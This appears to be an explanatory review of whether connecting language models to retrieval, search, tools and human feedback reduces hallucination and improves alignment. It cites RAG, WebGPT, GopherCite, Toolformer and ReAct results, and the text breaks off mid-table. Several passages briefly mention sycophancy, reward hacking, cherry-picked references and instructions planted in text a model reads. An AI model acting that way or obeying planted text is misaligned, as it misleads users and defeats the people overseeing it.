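# Whether connecting language models to outside knowledge, tools and people reduces hallucination and improves alignment

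## What the proposal says and what it first rested on

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text piece by piece, following statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. These models produce falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination, and they do not always behave as people need or want, which researchers call misalignment. Since about 2020, many researchers have tried to address both faults by connecting models to things outside themselves, such as document collections, search engines, calculators and people who correct mistakes. In *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered this work into a single research programme and argued that a model in regular exchange with the outside world should hallucinate less and serve people better.

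### One invented citation

Invented citations are a convenient test case because a paper either exists or does not. They also seem to be common. Naddaf and Quill's *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* reports a *Nature* analysis suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might include invalid, AI-generated references.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper attributed to the education researchers Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, who have published on related subjects. The paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar by the time Tay described it. Tay adds that references to non-existent papers circulated before language models did, so a model may not have invented this one. But models do invent references like it, and the case helps show what outside help can and cannot do.

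Suppose a student asks a chatbot what Williamson and Piattoeva have written together. If the model answers from memory, it can draw only on its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. The weights encode associations between the two names, their field and the usual form of titles in that field. From these associations, the model can produce a plausible reference even if no such paper exists. This is a reference failure, a term that also covers references whose details identify the wrong work. In a content-grounding failure, the source exists but does not support the model's claim about it. The model could also abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". Whether it abstains at the right moments depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

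With a search engine, the model can look up the reference by writing a tool call, a request that runs an outside program and returns the result. Developers can also build a system that fetches relevant text and gives it to the model to answer from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search of publishers' own catalogues would find nothing, and the model would have good reason to drop the reference. But a search of Google Scholar could return an entry for the nonexistent paper and dozens of works that cite it. According to Information Matters, scholarly search systems also collect the citations that appear inside other papers, so an article that nobody wrote can appear to be real.

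The right person can settle the matter. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026) recounts how Williamson used Google Scholar to follow a citation to an article he never wrote. If he told the chatbot that the paper does not exist, the model would probably withdraw the reference for the rest of the conversation, but its weights would not change, and the next student might receive the same reference. For a lasting change, developers have to train the model on such corrections, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. People also correct models wrongly, and a model that gives in to a mistaken user shows sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth.

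### Hallucination, alignment and grounding

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that computer vision researchers first used "hallucination" in a positive sense, for software that fills in missing detail in an image. In work on language it came to mean an error. Ji and colleagues define it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and they divide it into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a news article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, as when the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention. Such an addition may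 still be true, and it may even improve the summary. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world.

This definition suits a summariser, which always has a source text, but a chatbot that answers from memory has none. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore widen the term to cover content that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier statements or established facts. They count unverifiable statements as conflicts with fact, though they acknowledge that other researchers disagree. The older terms are still used, for instance in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), alongside a newer division between factual and faithfulness errors. The broad sense works best for chatbots. In this sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement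 that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported.

Studies that define hallucination differently count different errors. A model that copies the phantom paper from its Google Scholar entry is faithful to the text it retrieved. A researcher who checks answers only against that text would record a success, while one who looks for the paper itself would record a hallucination. Error rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not directly comparable, and a method can improve one rate without changing the other.

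Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour fits what people need and value. Researchers often sum it up as being helpful, honest and harmless. Hallucination and misalignment overlap at honesty, since a model that invents a reference when it could have abstained is also failing to be honest.

Grounding has two senses that are easily confused. In discussions of hallucination, it means tying a statement to evidence that supports it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call a close relative of this "epistemic grounding", the link between language and the information in a knowledge base. Their early example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that searched a store of rules and facts to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. The other sense is philosophical and concerns how words come to be about things. A clearer name for it is experience grounding, after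 *Experience Grounds Language* by Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), who argue that text alone cannot supply everything that meaning requires. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model that has only read about them may pick up that oranges and baseballs both roll, but an agent that has handled all three can also compare their weight, texture and peel. Bisk and colleagues place the settings in which a machine might learn language on a scale that starts with small text collections and moves through the internet, perception and physical action to social life.

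Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute part of this. They argue that a model's internal states can refer to the world without a body or a camera, and that some text-only models, particularly those trained with RLHF, may already meet the conditions for doing so. This dispute has little bearing on whether a model cites real papers, because experience with physical objects doesn't help a system tell whether a paper exists.

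### The programme of 2023

Wang and colleagues list several faults in language models: misalignment with human needs, poor interpretability, hallucination, imprecise arithmetic, inadequate grounding in experience and limited ability to do complex reasoning. They propose treating the language model as an agent "capable of observing, acting, and receiving feedback in a loop with external objects". Observation covers every kind of input, and action covers every kind of output, including edits to existing text and requests for outside help. Feedback is any message that comes back, such as a person's score for an answer. They then sort the external objects into four groups and match each group with the faults it is meant to address.

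| Outside object | What the model gets from it | Faults it should treat |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Prompts, corrections, scores, settings | Misalignment with human needs and values |
| Knowledge bases, including the internet | Facts about the subject at hand | Hallucination |
| Models and tools | Calculation, search, code execution, specialist help | Weak reasoning, unfaithful answers, imprecise arithmetic |
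| Environments, real or simulated | Observations, rewards, the results of actions | Inadequate experience grounding |

The groups overlap in practice. A search engine is a tool that gives access to a knowledge base, and people can describe a scene to a model that has no camera. Wang and colleagues separate systems that draw on outside knowledge during training from systems that consult it while they answer. Only the second kind can look up the student's question. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish conversing with a model, which generally leaves its parameters unchanged, from collecting people's ratings, which developers can use to retrain it. Since involving real users is expensive, developers often train a second model to imitate users' preferences and partly stand in for them.

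The definition is very wide. It covers ordinary chat and even some arrangements that involve nothing outside the model. For example, a model that calls itself repeatedly to solve parts of a problem counts as self-interaction. The proposal's knowledge retrieval category includes methods in which a language model writes its own background passage and then answers from it. Such methods may help a model use what it has already learned, but they bring in no new evidence. If a model wrote an abstract of the phantom paper before citing it, the abstract would be invented too. The claim about hallucination is therefore more plausible for a narrower kind of interaction, a loop in which the model observes, acts and receives feedback from something outside itself.

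### The two citations behind the claim

Wang and colleagues make their central claim in the introduction, where they write that interactive language processing has "the potential to address limitations such as hallucination" and alignment. They cite Ji and colleagues for hallucination and *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) for alignment. Readers could take these citations as support for the whole claim or only as sources that describe the two faults. The difference matters because a work can establish that a fault exists without offering evidence that interaction reduces it.

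Ji and colleagues establish that hallucination exists. They report an analysis of three of the best summarisation systems of the time, in which 25% of the summaries contained hallucinated content. They add that a summary full of such content could still score highly on ROUGE, a standard measure that compares a summary's wording with a reference text.

Ji and colleagues also offer some second-hand evidence of a remedy. They describe experiments in which Shuster and colleagues added a retriever to dialogue systems and found that it reduced hallucination without harming the conversation. Ji and colleagues give no figure for the reduction. Elsewhere they mention a summarisation system whose factual consistency improved when its designers supplied knowledge from Wikipedia. The citation therefore supports Wang and colleagues, who also cite it earlier in the introduction for the more specific claim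 that knowledge bases can help to alleviate hallucination.

But the same survey also gives reasons for caution. In its chapter on systems that search for documents and then compose an answer, Ji and colleagues call hallucination "quite a common problem". They attribute it to the retriever, which may fetch irrelevant documents, and to the model, which may add or distort material as it writes. The documents may also contradict one another. For fact-checking against the whole web, they consider the trustworthiness of search results an open research problem.

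Ji and colleagues also describe causes of hallucination that a knowledge base does not remove. They argue that some hallucination comes from training examples in which the target text contains more than the source. In one dataset that paired Wikipedia's fact boxes with the opening sentences of biographies, 62% of those sentences held information that the box lacked, and a model trained on such pairs learns to add information. Methods of choosing words that add randomness for variety also tend to increase hallucination. Finally, they cite evidence that large models prioritize their parametric knowledge over the input, and such a model can ignore a good document even when it has one.

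The citation for alignment is much weaker. Wolf and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that if training leaves any probability of a bad behaviour, some prompt can bring that behaviour out, and they extend the result to conversations. In the 2023 scheme, the person who writes those prompts is an outside object in the loop, so alignment fails through interaction. Wolf and colleagues do mention earlier experiments in which human feedback improved models' scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they accept that current methods work to some extent. But they also conjecture that such training may make the remaining bad behaviour easier to prompt. Their own contribution is a limit on alignment, which is not evidence that interaction improves it.

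Wang and colleagues cite better evidence a page earlier, where they use two 2022 studies of RLHF, one by Ouyang and colleagues and the other by Bai and colleagues, to support the claim that people can align models. The alignment half of the proposal depends on experiments of that kind. In 2023, the proposal rested on some indirect evidence about retrieval and a separate body of work about human feedback. Neither shows that a single mechanism called interaction reduces both hallucination and misalignment.

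### What the authors conceded

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of source have drawbacks. A fixed collection of documents, which developers can control, may be incomplete or out of date, while the internet covers far more but may be "more noisy or even more misleading". Their main answer is better retrieval, together with filters for irrelevant material. Better retrieval would help with the phantom paper only if the system could tell a record of a publication from a record of other people's citations. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that giving ChatGPT a persona, one way of tailoring it to users, can make its output up to six times as toxic.

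They introduce their seventh section, on ethics and safety, as covering harmful content and misinformation, but it covers education, social bias and privacy instead. They connect a risk to interaction itself only under privacy, where they note that people who use models more actively may leak more personal information. The section doesn't mention that a model that can act on the world can do damage there, or that a model that reads outside text can take in instructions someone has planted in it. This is a notable gap because they describe elsewhere in the survey how plugins let ChatGPT book travel and order groceries.

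In the eighth section, on future work, the authors divide alignment into value alignment and factual alignment. Factual alignment means that a model should admit when it lacks the knowledge to answer. To improve it, they suggest tools that detect blind spots from the model's own confidence, and methods for editing the knowledge in its weights. Both remedies operate inside the model. For value alignment, they warn of reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward model and earns high scores without the intended behaviour. They also describe the evaluation of interactive systems as "still barren", and call for standard benchmarks and for tests of the process of interaction as well as its result. Without such tests, the claim that interaction reduces hallucination and improves alignment was a reasonable hypothesis supported by a few encouraging results.

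Researchers have since disagreed about nearly every part of that hypothesis, including what causes hallucination. If models make things up because they lack facts, a search engine supplies the missing facts. Another view is that training and testing reward a confident guess over "I don't know". In that case, search gives models fewer occasions to guess but leaves the incentive in place. How much search reduces errors has to be measured, and the result may differ between an obscure date and a medical question. A model can also find the right document, cite it correctly and still misreport its contents, which a reader who never opens the link won't notice. Connecting a model to people and texts can improve alignment by helping it learn what users need, but it can also lead the model to flatter users or act against the person it is working for.

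## The case for giving models outside knowledge

Supporters of connecting models to documents argue that a model's weights store rare facts poorly, cost a lot to update and give readers nothing to check. A program can fetch a document when someone asks a question, an editor can replace it when the facts change, and a reader can open it to check the answer.

### Why weights are a poor store for rare facts

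Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text, so a fact that appears in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears in two. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each test question, they counted the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models did better on questions with more such documents. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. Models have grown a great deal since, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that this has mainly improved average performance, and that failures on rare, specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge persist.

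In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested models on scholarly references, the same kind of fact as the phantom paper. They asked 38 models to list ten references on each of 24 topics. An automated service looked up the 8,913 references the models returned, and each received a score from 0 to 1 that combined accuracy with relevance. (Smith co-founded the service, so the other four authors tested it against human reviewers. It agreed with the reviewers on 94.4% of ratings and never passed a fabricated reference.) The largest model of known size, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

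Smith and colleagues fit a formula to the scores of 16 of the models:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula is based on the idea that a model has to store more facts than it can keep separate, so the facts interfere with one another. Frequent mention strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less noise. Together, P and S explain about 60% of the variation in the scores.

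Because size enters as a logarithm, every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount to the sum in the brackets, so rare topics require very large models. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the score on rural dropout to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly thirty times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model behind the formula had 405 billion parameters, and the study is correlational. But it gives some idea of how much bigger models would have to be to learn rare facts, and Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for the rarest ones.

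The position paper *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) raises the other two complaints, about updating and checking, and argues that models with retrieval should replace models without it. To keep a model without retrieval up to date, a developer has to train it further, which is expensive and can damage what it learned earlier. Removing a private or copyrighted text from the weights is harder still, because nobody can easily trace which parts of the model it influenced. With a separate document store, a developer can add or delete a file, and the system can show the reader the passages it used. Asai and colleagues cite evidence that these passages support an answer better than passages looked up after the answer is written. They add that a model that doesn't have to memorise everything can be much smaller.

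### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system is still a good guide to the basic steps. They first split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. Short passages let the system fetch the few relevant lines without the rest of a long article.

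The next step is to build an index, so that the system doesn't have to read every passage for every question. The two main kinds are sparse and dense. A sparse index records which words each passage contains. The standard method, BM25, favours passages that share words with the question, especially uncommon words. This works well for an unusual surname such as Piattoeva, but a search about heart attacks may miss a passage that only uses the term "myocardial infarction". A dense index is meant to find such passages. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for each question. The encoders are trained to place a question's vector near those of the passages that answer it. The system then looks for the passages whose vectors match the question's most closely.

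Lewis and colleagues compared a dense retriever with BM25. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, their system gave exactly the expected answer 44.0% of the time with the dense retriever and 31.8% with BM25. On a fact-checking task where most claims were about named people and things, BM25 did slightly better, at 75.1% against 74.5%.

The system then ranks the candidates and keeps the best few. A dense retriever encodes the question and each passage separately and compares them only at the end, which is fast but crude. Some designs add a re-ranker, which compares the question with each passage in more detail. This would take far too long for 21 million passages but is practical for the few that the first search returned.

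Finally, the system places the chosen passages beside the question, and the language model writes an answer from both. Lewis and colleagues describe the whole process with one equation:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

In this equation, x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is a retrieved passage. The retriever gives each passage a weight, p(z|x), and the model writes answer y with probability p(y|x,z) given the question and that passage. The system multiplies these two numbers for each passage it kept, then adds up the products (Σ_z) to get p(y|x), the probability that it gives answer y. Suppose the retriever gives one passage a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3. If the model would write a certain answer with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, the system gives that answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

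This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that the whole answer comes from a single passage. A second version, RAG-Token, repeats the sum for each token, the word or piece of a word that the model writes next, so an answer can combine several passages. When Lewis and colleagues asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, RAG-Token relied on one passage as it began the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the start of each title, no passage dominated. Apparently, the model could already complete the titles from its training and needed the passages only to prompt it.

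The equation also makes it possible to train both parts together. Nobody has to label the right passage for each training question, because training raises the weight of passages that make the correct answer more likely. Asai and colleagues note that many later systems skip this joint training and paste the retrieved text into an existing model's prompt. This requires less training, but they argue that it leaves the two parts poorly adapted to each other, so the model may write things that the passages don't support or be distracted by irrelevant text.

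### The first experiments

RAG-Sequence, which retrieves passages before answering, gave the expected answer to 44.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. T5, which answered from its weights alone, reached 36.6% at best, and 34.5% without extra training on facts. T5 had 11 billion parameters, while the model that wrote RAG's answers had 400 million. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was still right 11.8% of the time, so it was also drawing on its weights.

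Lewis and colleagues tested factual accuracy more directly with *Jeopardy!*-style quiz clues. Human judges compared 452 pairs of clues, one from RAG and one from BART, the same kind of model without retrieval. They counted a clue as factual if trusted outside sources could confirm it. RAG's clue was more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. In the rest, the judges rated both clues good (11.7%), rated both poor (17.7%) or reached no majority (20.8%). Retrieval clearly helped, but the pairs with two poor clues show that many errors remained.

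"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested whether replacing the documents would update the system. The researchers asked RAG who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the year of the documents didn't match the year of the leaders, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The researchers did not retrain the system between the two runs. This strongly supports the claim that replacing the documents updates the system, but it also means that a system with old documents will give outdated answers.

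Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about chat in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, the experiment that Ji and colleagues described without giving a figure. They used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations in which one of the two speakers could consult Wikipedia, and tested the systems on topics absent from the training conversations. Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each system. They saw the conversation, a person's reply, the text that person had used, and the retrieved document closest to the system's reply. They identified hallucination by answering the question "Is some of the model output factually incorrect? An admixture of ideas?" and could also mark a reply as unclear.

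| System | Documents retrieved | Replies with hallucination | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no retrieval | None | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

FiD-RAG, the best system, processes each document separately and then uses all of them together to generate its response. When asked about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART generated a reply that said he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG's output gave the correct birth year, 1977, and described him as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made.

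The fall from 68.2% to 7.9% is very large and unlikely to be an accident of the method. The exact figures are less reliable, because the sample was small, the judges worked in the laboratory that built the systems, and they could have guessed from the documents on display which replies came from a system with retrieval. BART was also a weak starting point by later standards. More surprisingly, FiD-RAG hallucinated more than twice as often with 25 documents as with five. Shuster and colleagues concluded that adding documents can harm the output in subtle ways.

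### Models that run their own searches

The systems described so far search once, usually with the user's own words. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later designs, explains why this fails on harder questions. To answer where the director of a certain film went to university, for example, the system has to find the director's name before it can search for the university, and a single search on the original question may return neither. A one-search system also cannot try again if the first results are poor.

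The first systems to search several times did so at fixed intervals, such as after every few words. Later systems let the model decide when to search. Mishra and colleagues describe this as a loop. At step t the model has a working memory, M_t, which at first holds only the user's question. The model picks an action, a_t, according to a policy, π(a_t|M_t), which gives the probability of each action given the memory. The action may be a search with a new query, a step of reasoning, a call to another tool, or a decision to stop. The system adds the result to the memory, and the loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit. This is much closer than one-shot RAG to what Wang and colleagues mean by interaction, because each result can change the next action. But a mistake that enters the memory early can mislead the model at every later step, which Mishra and colleagues list among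 the main risks.

In *WebGPT*, an early example from OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, go back, or save a quotation as a reference. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotations. It learned the commands from about 6,000 demonstrations by people who used the same browser. Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers, and used them to train a reward model. The final system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

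Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, and both figures were better than GPT-3's.

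None of these figures is a hallucination rate. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3, partly because of the earlier result from Shuster and colleagues. They did not test this directly because their judges found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They also warned that their training rewarded references that judges would find convincing, which could teach a model to cherry-pick. When asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT quoted an unreliable page and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

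### Quoting evidence and declining to answer

A reader given only a web link still has to search the page for the evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that attached a short quotation to each answer. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google unchanged, then wrote an answer and a quotation from one of the results. The software restricted the quotation to text that appeared word for word in the source, so GopherCite could not invent one. Human judges then decided whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true.

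GopherCite's answers met both conditions for 80% of the questions in a filtered set from Natural Questions and 67% in a filtered set from ELI5. For the Natural Questions set, reference answers that people had written and matched with evidence from Wikipedia met both conditions 83.5% of the time. The samples were small, with 115 and 121 questions.

Menick and colleagues then let the system abstain by replying "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold on the reward model. When it attempted about 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among its attempts rose to around 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. Out of 100 Natural Questions, the system without abstention gave about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With abstention, it gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones and declined the other 30. Abstaining therefore avoided 13 bad answers but lost 17 good ones,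 a tradeoff that may be sensible for medical questions but not for trivia.

GopherCite also showed that a genuine quotation can support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, judges found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. The original Gopher model, without search, scored 21.2% on the second measure. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that such questions are difficult when answers must be backed by a quotation, because few pages state that energy drinks don't make people grow wings. Their system also relied on whatever Google returned, whereas Nakano and colleagues had told their judges to favour trustworthy sources. This may help explain why WebGPT did so much better on TruthfulQA, although the two teams ran the test differently.

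### Which facts retrieval helps with

If weights store common facts well and rare facts badly, retrieval should help mostly with rare ones. Mallen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions such as who directed a film or in what city a person was born. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, larger models did little better than small ones. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and the strongest version of GPT-3 that they tested answered 19%. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat GPT-3 on these questions.

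For well-known subjects, retrieval helped little and sometimes made answers worse. Mallen and colleagues compared GPT-3's answers with and without the top passage from a dense retriever, and checked how often that passage contained the correct answer.

| GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with retrieval | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
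| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of seven percentage points. When retrieval introduced an error, the retrieved passage usually didn't contain the answer, and GPT-3 relied on it instead of what it had learned in training.

As a remedy, Mallen and colleagues proposed Adaptive Retrieval, which consults the retriever only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold. The best version answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects it used a passage that GPT-3 had written for itself, so part of the gain came from better use of what the model already knew. These results come from questions built from a template, a single retrieved passage and a model from 2022. Bad passages may mislead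 current models at a different rate, but retrieval still has the most to offer on subjects the model knows little about.

### Dividing the error in two

A system with retrieval can fail to find the answer, or find it and misreport it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the second kind of failure. They gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named a temple that wasn't in the text.

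A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of failure combine. Suppose retrieval finds the answer to 80% of questions, and the model misreports 10% of the retrieved answers. When retrieval fails, the model guesses and is wrong 60% of the time. Of every 100 questions, the model then gets 8 wrong by misreporting the answer and 12 wrong by guessing, for a total error rate of 20% (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20). A developer could lower this rate by improving retrieval, the model's reporting of retrieved answers, or its responses when retrieval fails.

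| Change | Calculation | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 20% |
| Retrieval finds 90% of answers | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 15% |
| Model misreports 5% of found answers | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 16% |
| Model abstains on half of the misses | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 14% |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 7.5% |

Each improvement alone would still leave some errors. Perfect retrieval would leave an error rate of 10%, because the model would misreport one answer in ten. Perfect reading would leave 12%. Abstaining after every failed search would leave 8%, but it would discard the 40% of guesses that were right. The abstention row assumes that the model can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones, so it gives up two correct answers for every three wrong ones it avoids. A better-calibrated model would give up fewer correct answers.

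The same arithmetic shows how retrieval can increase errors even when a failed search doesn't mislead the model. Suppose the questions concern famous subjects, and the model alone is wrong only 5% of the time. If it still misreports 10% of what it finds, the total error with retrieval is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%, compared with 5% without it.

The figures from Mallen and colleagues can be divided in the same way. Their retriever's top passage contained the answer to about 42% of the questions, and GPT-3 got about 16% of those wrong. It got about 90% of the remaining 58% wrong. Misreading therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 59% total error rate, and failed retrieval for the other 52. Perfect reading would have reduced the error rate only to 52%, whereas a retriever that always found the answer would have reduced it to about 16%, if GPT-3 kept misreading at the same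 rate.

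## The case for tools that compute and check, and the problem of invented tool use

Retrieval can only find an answer that somebody has already written down. A web page is unlikely to contain the product of two particular twelve-digit numbers, the output of a new program or a verdict on a new mathematical proof. Without tools, a model has to guess or work through the steps in text, where an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. A calculator gives the exact product, a code interpreter runs the program and returns its output, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. Supporters of tools argue that exact computation prevents some errors and that independent checks catch others.

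### How a model can learn to call a tool

A tool helps only if the model calls it at the right moment and with the right input. Marking thousands of such moments by hand is expensive, and the calls that people consider useful may not be the ones that help a model. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead used the model's own predictions to find helpful calls.

They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of ordinary web text. After seeing a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible calls into the text for five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. Software ran the calls, and Schick and colleagues kept a call only if it passed this test:

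L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text that follows the call. Each token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, multiplied by a weight that shrinks to zero after five tokens. L⁺ is the loss when the model sees both the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is smaller. The difference L⁻ − L⁺ measures how much the result itself helped, and τ is the smallest improvement that counts.

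In one of their example sentences, 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Just before "29%", the model can call the calculator to divide 400 by 1,400, which returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.06 with the call alone and 0.90 with the result. The first token has a weight of one third, so its loss falls from 0.94 (−⅓ ln 0.06) to 0.04 (−⅓ ln 0.90). If the loss on the other tokens stays the same, the improvement is 0.90. The call would pass at τ = 0.5 but fail at τ = 1.0. In the real data, 3,680 calculator calls passed at 0.5 and 994 at 1.0.

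The test usually separated good calls from bad ones. A call asking for the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, scored 2.08. In a sentence about 85 hospital patients, or 23% of a group, the model divided 85 by 23, a meaningless call that scored −0.02. But on a line about "this fast train to success", a search that returned an irrelevant passage about a 1971 pop single scored 0.92. The test also measures agreement with the existing text, which may be wrong. If a web page misstated the length of the Nile, the correct length could make the text harder to predict, and the test would then discard a good call.

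Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in place. When the resulting model, Toolformer, writes a call, software runs the tool and inserts the result before the model continues. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%. The same model scored 14.8% with its calls blocked, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. Toolformer still got most of the problems wrong, since a calculator does not check whether the model has entered the right calculation.

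Toolformer was also somewhat selective about when to call a tool. In one test, it had to complete statements with a missing fact. When it called a tool only if a call was the most likely next step, it did so for 40.3% of the statements. It got 44.3% of the others right, compared with 34.9% for the whole set without tools, so it tended to skip the easier ones. Overall accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% when Schick and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the model called a tool 98.1% of the time. Calling a tool almost every time therefore worked better in this test, though Toolformer's training did not account for the computation each call requires.

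### Reasoning between calls

Toolformer could make only one call per question, so it could not use one result to choose the next call. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let a model alternate between reasoning and acting. They showed Google's PaLM a few worked examples and gave it three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page and read the first five sentences, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. Between actions it wrote "thoughts", which had no effect outside the model but stayed in its context and could influence later steps. In shortened form, the trace for a question about which of two magazines started first looks like this:

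| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the starting date of each magazine | Search for *Arthur's Magazine* | An American periodical published from 1844 to 1846 |
| 2 | It started in 1844, so I need the other date | Search for *First for Women* | A women's magazine that started in 1989 |
| 3 | 1844 is earlier than 1989 | Finish with *Arthur's Magazine* | None |

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but cannot search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly worse, answering 27.4% of questions correctly against 29.4% for chain-of-thought. To find out why, they read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts from each method. They counted an attempt as hallucinated if it contained invented facts or reasoning.

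| Result of the hand count | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers due to hallucination | 56% | 0% |
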